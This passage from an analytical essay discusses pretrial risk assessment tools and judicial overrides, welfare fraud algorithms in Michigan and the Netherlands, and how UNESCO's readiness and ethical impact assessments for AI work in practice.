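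A ban on overrides would therefore improve the average decision, but it would lose what the best judges know. It would also raise due process problems, since a defendant is entitled to a hearing before an official who can change the outcome. Abu Elyounes recommends that courts record how often judges depart from a score and why. With those records, a court could find out which judges' overrides improve decisions and what those judges notice.

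Judges also respond to advice that contains no new information. Kentucky's 2011 policy added recommendations to predictions that judges already had, so Albright could measure the effect of the recommendations alone, and found that they made judges more lenient. A likely reason is that if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state had advised release.

Defendants did not benefit equally from that cover. A separate Kentucky study, which Abu Elyounes cites, found that Black and white defendants in the same county had similar scores and similar outcomes. But across the state, courts released white defendants at much higher rates, because judges in mostly white counties had relaxed their bail practices more. An audit of the tool alone would have missed this disparity. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges as weighing scores against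 bureaucratic, legal and political pressures while protecting their own legitimacy. Those pressures may well differ between counties.

### The case against using the tools at all

Abu-Elyounes ended her article with a report card on the states from the Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for bail reform. In 2017 the institute graded each state partly on how many of its residents lived where courts used a risk assessment tool, and only New Jersey got an A. Within months of her article, the institute had publicly opposed the tools.

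The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argued that the tools perpetuate racism because developers build them from biased data. It also argued that they cannot accurately predict who will flee or commit a violent crime, and that they label people "risky" who are likely to succeed. A group of researchers responded in an open letter to the charges of poor accuracy and racial bias, and to the claim that the tools increase detention. They wrote that the tools can reduce detention for both people of color and white people when courts actually use the results.

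The institute's point about labels is hard to dispute. In the federal study, only 36 percent of defendants in the highest PTRA category missed court or committed a new crime. The study also found the PTRA less accurate at predicting violent crime than crime in general, though the risk of violence is the main reason most people would accept for jailing someone who is legally innocent.

The evidence on race is more mixed than the institute acknowledged. The PTRA ranked Black and white defendants about equally well, but it overestimated the risk of rearrest for Hispanic defendants. In Kentucky, the PSA gave Black defendants who missed court lower scores than white defendants who missed court. But these studies mostly measure rearrest, so they can't refute the institute's objection that arrests themselves reflect biased policing.

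The researchers' reply about detention is correct but incomplete. New Jersey's pretrial detention fell by 34 percent after it adopted the PSA statewide, and crime fell too. But New Jersey almost eliminated money bail in the same reform, so these declines can't be attributed to the tool alone. Abu Elyounes similarly notes that the most successful jurisdictions combined a tool with limits on money bail and investment in alternatives to jail. A state that accepts both the institute's point about labels and the researchers' point about detention could use scores to release low-risk people quickly without treating a high score as sufficient grounds for jail.

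### Benefit fraud and the human in the loop

A bail judge who uses a risk tool still makes the final decision. In *Computer Says No!* (2021), Elyounes turned to welfare agencies and their "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who apply the rules to individuals. Governments often promise to keep a human in the loop when they automate this work, but the two fraud-detection systems she compared left that person with very different amounts of discretion.

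Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS. Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans ruled by computers* (2019) explains that it relied on a single signal, a mismatch between what a claimant and a former employer reported. An honest person can easily cause one by misreading a form. MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, as Gilman points out in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, and its notices were worded so that people would admit to fraud without meaning to. The system could then cut off benefits and collect the supposed debt, with penalties of 400 percent. An audit later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. More than a thousand people declared bankruptcy.

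The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment used its system, SyRI, to look for several types of welfare fraud. SyRI automated only the collection and analysis of data. Human examiners investigated the people it flagged and reached their own conclusions. A court in The Hague stopped its use in February 2020 because the legislation behind it did not adequately protect private life.

SyRI was separate from the tax authority's childcare benefits scandal, the subject of Abu-Elyounes's 2021 op-ed. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Abu-Elyounes compares the Michigan system with SyRI, while *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) compares it with the childcare case.

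| | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| What the system automated | Detection, the finding of fraud, benefit cuts and debt collection | Data collection and analysis |
| What officials could still decide | Very little | Whether a flagged person had committed fraud |
| What she would change | Limit the algorithm to a few parts of detection and investigation | Have people oversee key decisions, including whom to investigate |

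Elyounes prefers the Dutch arrangement because the examiner had a well-defined decision to make. But in practice the algorithm determined who came under investigation, and an examiner who sees only flagged files cannot tell whom the system missed. An investigation can also harm an innocent person long before it concludes. She proposes bringing in human judgment earlier, for instance by having an official check the reasons for a flag before opening a case.

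She also blames poor technical design and the political setting, and does not claim that more human involvement would have saved either system. In Michigan, an official with a large caseload and the same incomplete data might have approved many of the same false accusations.

Green (2021) is more skeptical. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it lets agencies adopt faulty systems with a false sense of security. The record of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm fits his argument, although the 10 percent who succeeded suggest that some people can provide this oversight. Green would require an agency to show that its form of human oversight works, and then get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. Under that rule, Michigan would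 have had to show in advance that its staff could recognize an honest mistake in the files MiDAS gave them.

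## How UNESCO's readiness and impact assessments work

Green's rule would need a law, which UNESCO cannot pass. UNESCO works instead through the Recommendation its member states adopted in 2021. Under the Recommendation, governments should write its principles into national policy, in areas including data, gender and the environment, and assess how AI systems affect human rights. They should not use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their general conduct. A human should make the final decision wherever the effects would be hard to reverse. The Recommendation is voluntary, so governments face no penalty for ignoring it.

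In the Rathenau Instituut's *Worldwide harmonisation AI can harm regional values*, someone who worked on the draft Recommendation says negotiators tend to weaken such texts until they mean very little. To avoid this, the drafters included a readiness tool, so that a state could endorse the whole Recommendation while accepting that some parts were not yet relevant there. This made agreement easier, but it also gives reluctant governments an acceptable reason to delay.

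UNESCO built two tools to help states apply the Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire and process for judging how prepared a country is to do so. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) is a procedure for examining the likely effects of a particular AI system. In a flyer, UNESCO justifies both tools by saying that it is impossible to regulate every aspect of AI without stifling innovation.

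Abu-Elyounes's Berkman Klein Center profile describes her leading role in implementation, but neither tool's document lists her or anyone else as an individual author. UNESCO credits the RAM to its Secretariat, with guidance from a group of more than 20 experts. Abu-Elyounes does not seem to have published a signed account of either tool, so the positions described here are UNESCO's. Her clearest link to the tools in print is a footnote in the EIA.

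### What the RAM asks a country

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) starts with five general questions. One is whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The questions after these five are grouped under five dimensions, most of which combine policy questions with numerical data.

| Dimension | Sample question | Sample figure |
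|---|---|---|
| Legal | Does buying an AI system require special approval? | Score on a cybersecurity index |
| Social and cultural | Is there data to train AI systems in indigenous languages? | Gender gap in internet use |
| Scientific and educational | Do any courses teach both technical and ethical aspects of AI? | AI ethics publications per capita |
| Economic | Is there a strategy for AI's effect on jobs? | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills |
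| Technical and infrastructural | Does the country help set AI standards? | Share of people with electricity |

For most questions about a law or policy, UNESCO also asks whether anyone has assessed how well it works and requests a link to the evidence. A ministry therefore can't get full credit for a law that hasn't been put into practice.

On procurement, UNESCO also asks whether the country keeps a list of certified AI vendors, whether certification covers ethics as well as technical quality, and whether it is mandatory. Under due process, it asks whether courts or regulators can request information about a system's inner workings, which matters for tools whose workings are secret, such as COMPAS. But no question covers the courts' own use of algorithms, so a country could complete the RAM without mentioning algorithms used in bail decisions.

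Some of the figures have little to do with ethics, such as the number of Kaggle grandmasters (top-ranked competitors on a data science website) per capita and the distance to the nearest data center. A rich country could do well on many of these even if one of its benefits agencies ran a system as bad as Michigan's.

### Who does the work and what comes out

UNESCO starts by seeking support from senior officials so that the assessors can work freely with government agencies. At the same time, it sets up a national team, ideally with people from its regional office, the country's UNESCO commission, government, universities, civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organization conducts the assessment with the team's support. If money is short, one consultant may cover several countries. UNESCO trains the team and can fill in many of the figures beforehand from public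 databases.

Participants in a mid-term workshop look for missing information, and a wider group comments on the draft report at a concluding workshop. UNESCO also presents the EIA there, so that the national team can discuss adopting it.

The final report describes where the country stands on each dimension and what it is already doing. It also contains a roadmap of the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. UNESCO designs the roadmap in consultation with the government, then publishes the report on its online observatory. A country can repeat the process later to track its progress. UNESCO says it does not aim to rank countries, though it allows comparisons on specific topics.

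In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) reported that over 70 countries were implementing the RAM. In Kenya, 17 percent of the rural population had internet access, compared with 44 percent of the urban population. In South Africa, only 15 percent of people had basic computer skills, about a third of the global average. Chile's ministries did not coordinate well on data quality and sharing, and the government lacked information on how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities.

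Kenya's RAM found that rural areas have worse internet access, which officials probably already knew. The Chilean findings look more useful because they identify problems that ministries could start fixing themselves.

### Egypt's assessment

Egypt has held consultations, launched a report and done some follow-up work. The consultations brought together officials, companies, academics, civil society and young entrepreneurs, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts AI Readiness Assessment Methodology consultation*. The communications ministry launched the report with UNESCO's regional office in September 2025, using European Union funding.

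According to TechAfrica News (2025), the assessment identified three priorities: regulatory frameworks, institutional structures and capacity building. These are broad enough to fit almost any country. The outlet's examples of progress include open data and cloud-first policies, a plan to train 30,000 specialized engineers by 2030, and AI applications in justice and healthcare. Counting the justice applications as progress does not show that they are accurate or fair, which would require assessing each one separately.

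Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* notes that the report was not yet public at its launch. So outsiders could not check the findings when a senior UNESCO official said the assessment "confirms Egypt's commitment to building an ethical and inclusive AI ecosystem". An assessment meant to find gaps should be able to reach less flattering conclusions.

The clearest result so far is training. AI Spectrum India (2026) reported that UNESCO ran a three-part AI course for more than 90 civil servants from 25 ministries between March and May 2026. The course addresses the capacity-building priority, but it is harder to identify a rule that changed because of the RAM. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt*, by the local free-expression group AFTE, examines frameworks that include two editions of a national AI strategy, guidelines for generative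 AI and a code of ethics. Citizens usually cannot enforce documents of this kind in court.

Signs of legal change are stronger elsewhere. A UNESCO official has said that Chile reformed its data privacy law after the RAM exposed gaps in it. But Chile's Congress had been considering a new privacy law since 2017, so the RAM may have contributed to the reform without being its main cause. In Ukraine, UNESCO and a consulting firm launched a readiness assessment, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. UNESCO later hired a contractor to support the government on AI governance and data protection legislation, according to UNESCO's *Procurement of services in provision of policy and regulatory support* (2026). It is too early to know how Ukraine's parliament will respond to that work.

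### What the EIA asks about a system

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, because procurement is one of the main ways algorithms enter sensitive public services. Companies can also use it for systems they develop. The team should start the assessment at the design stage, use it to help choose a supplier and write the contract, and return to it regularly once the system is running.

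Buyers often cannot answer all the questions. UNESCO gives the example of an agency that does not own the underlying data or know exactly what the system will look like. That agency can describe the project, explain why it wants AI and say who is responsible for what. It can send most of the other questions to bidders and consider their answers when it picks a supplier.

In the first part, on scoping, the team describes what the system is for and whether people can opt out of its output or challenge it. The team has to explain why it prefers AI to a non-algorithmic option and say whether it considered simpler methods. It then checks for social scoring, mass surveillance and effects that are hard to reverse. UNESCO's examples of hard-to-reverse effects include setting prison sentences. Finally, the team names the person with ultimate authority and plans how to consult the people the system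 will affect, and it has to consider which of them have the least power to influence the system's development.

The second part applies the Recommendation's principles under seven headings: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness. Each heading has questions about procedures, then a table for benefits and a table for harms.

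The team rates the gravity of each harm on a four-step scale from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic". It records how likely the harm is, whom it would affect and for how long, and how easy it would be to repair. It then describes how far existing safeguards would reduce the harm and what else the team will do to address it. The team must also list the extreme cases that would warrant stopping the system immediately.

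### A court buys a risk tool

Suppose a county court wants to buy a pretrial risk assessment tool from a software company. The questions in this example come from UNESCO.

The court first has to say why it prefers an algorithm to other options, such as text reminders and travel vouchers, which might do more to prevent missed hearings. Next, the court must say whether the tool's effects could be hard to reverse. It should answer yes, because someone who spends weeks in jail can lose a job or a home. Under the Recommendation, a judge would then have to make the final decision.

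UNESCO asks which technical notion of fairness the system uses, and gives individual fairness, demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) and equal opportunity as examples. A footnote cites Abu-Elyounes's *Contextual Fairness* for a longer list. Like her, UNESCO does not prescribe one definition for every setting. But it does not ask why the chosen definition suits the decision, which is the central question of her article.

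Another question is whether accuracy, or any other performance metric the team used, differed between groups. Suppose a company sells the two-group tool from the earlier example and measures the share of high-risk labels that are correct. The company can truthfully report no difference, because that share is 60 percent in both groups. The court would learn that the false positive rates are 40 and 10 percent only if someone there knew to ask for them.

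The harm table is also hard to fill in consistently. UNESCO's "catastrophic" level covers deprivation of individual freedom, so wrongly jailing a defendant seems to belong there. Likelihood is less clear because UNESCO defines its levels with words such as "possible" and "probable", without numbers. If judges detain everyone the tool flags, most harmless defendants may still go free, but the court will almost certainly detain at least one of them. One team could therefore choose "medium" and another "very high" for the same tool.

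The most useful entry may be the one on when to stop using the tool. The court could promise to suspend it if a local test found a false positive rate above a set limit in any group, and write that promise into the contract. It would make this commitment before it had spent money on the tool and had a reason to defend it.

### Whether an assessment can stop a purchase

The court could buy the tool whatever answers it gave, because the EIA has no pass mark, no formula for combining the ratings and no requirement for outside approval of the result. The team should establish that the Recommendation does not prohibit the project and that using AI is proportionate before it moves past the scoping questions, but it makes that judgment itself. UNESCO acknowledges that severity ratings depend partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams".

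UNESCO encourages agencies to publish the completed EIA, but this too is optional, even though the foreword presents public access to information about AI systems as one of the EIA's two goals. A defense lawyer might therefore never learn that the court bought the tool despite rating wrongful detention as a catastrophic harm.

The questions on human oversight have a similar weakness. UNESCO warns that oversight can itself introduce bias and asks about override procedures and over-reliance on the system. Unlike Green, it does not ask for evidence that the people overseeing the system can recognize its mistakes. An agency could describe its override procedure in detail even if no official had ever used it successfully.

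UNESCO presents the EIA as a general method that each country has to adapt to its own regulations. A legislature could require agencies to complete an EIA before buying any high-risk system, and give an independent office the power to refuse the purchase. A country's answer to the RAM's question about special approval would show whether it already has such a process. The two tools could do more together than separately, but only if the government passes a law that links them.

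The RAM relies less on self-reporting than the EIA does. Government representatives sit on the national team, but an independent consultant does the assessment, many of the figures come from public databases, and people from outside government can object to the draft. How much they can object depends on who is chosen for the team and how safe it is to criticize the government in that country.

Both tools work less well in countries that lack data and expertise, which are also the countries that need them most. UNESCO accepts that teams may leave some RAM questions unanswered or use local data that is not fully comparable, so countries with poor statistics get a less precise assessment. A small court with no statistician will also struggle to judge a vendor's answers to the EIA. Outside donors, including Japan, the European Commission and the Patrick McGovern Foundation, have paid for many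 of the country assessments, so follow-up work may also depend on their priorities.

In a session that Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10* summarizes, an audience member questioned how effectively organizations like UNESCO define and enforce ethical standards. Partners at side events of UNESCO's 2025 ethics forum agreed to explore how their ideas could help refine the RAM, according to BRIDGES's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*. Later that year, UNESCO reported that it was refining the method and synthesizing the completed assessments. These steps would not give UNESCO the power to enforce standards, which only its member states could grant.

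### Implementation after the Riyadh forum

UNESCO held its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh in September 2026. Deputy Director-General Åsa Regnér told the opening session that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). She said the forum would explore how to put ethical principles into practice, which was still the main item on the agenda almost five years after the Recommendation.

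The EIA itself shows how hard it is to keep up with AI. It dates from 2023 and gives BERT and ChatGPT as examples of ready-made models. Its questions about overriding decisions still apply to AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, but it has no questions specifically about such agents.

The head of Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority told the forum that the host country had issued AI ethics principles in 2022 and launched a national AI risk management framework in 2026, according to Xinhua's Arabic dispatch *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026). The new framework has had little time to affect what agencies buy. The official also argued that countries should share common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures. Abu-Elyounes's work supports adapting rules to their setting, but in her articles the setting is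 a particular legal decision, such as bail. "National priorities" is a much looser standard, which a government could use to excuse nearly anything.

The forum also produced a joint statement after a closed ministerial meeting, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended the forum. The statement and attendance are good evidence of political interest, but little evidence of what happens in a procurement office.

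An evaluation that UNESCO commissioned in 2026 should be more informative. UNESCO sought a company to review its European-funded project to implement the Recommendation in 18 countries. The project ran from July 2023 to June 2026 and included pilots of both the RAM and the EIA. According to UNESCO's call for applicants, the company's main task was to assess how far the project had translated the Recommendation into national or regional institutions and regulations. The company was to conduct interviews, focus groups and an online survey, and finish by mid-September, around the time of the forum. UNESCO was choosing and paying the evaluator, but the interviews could at least check the official accounts against the changes people in those countries had seen.
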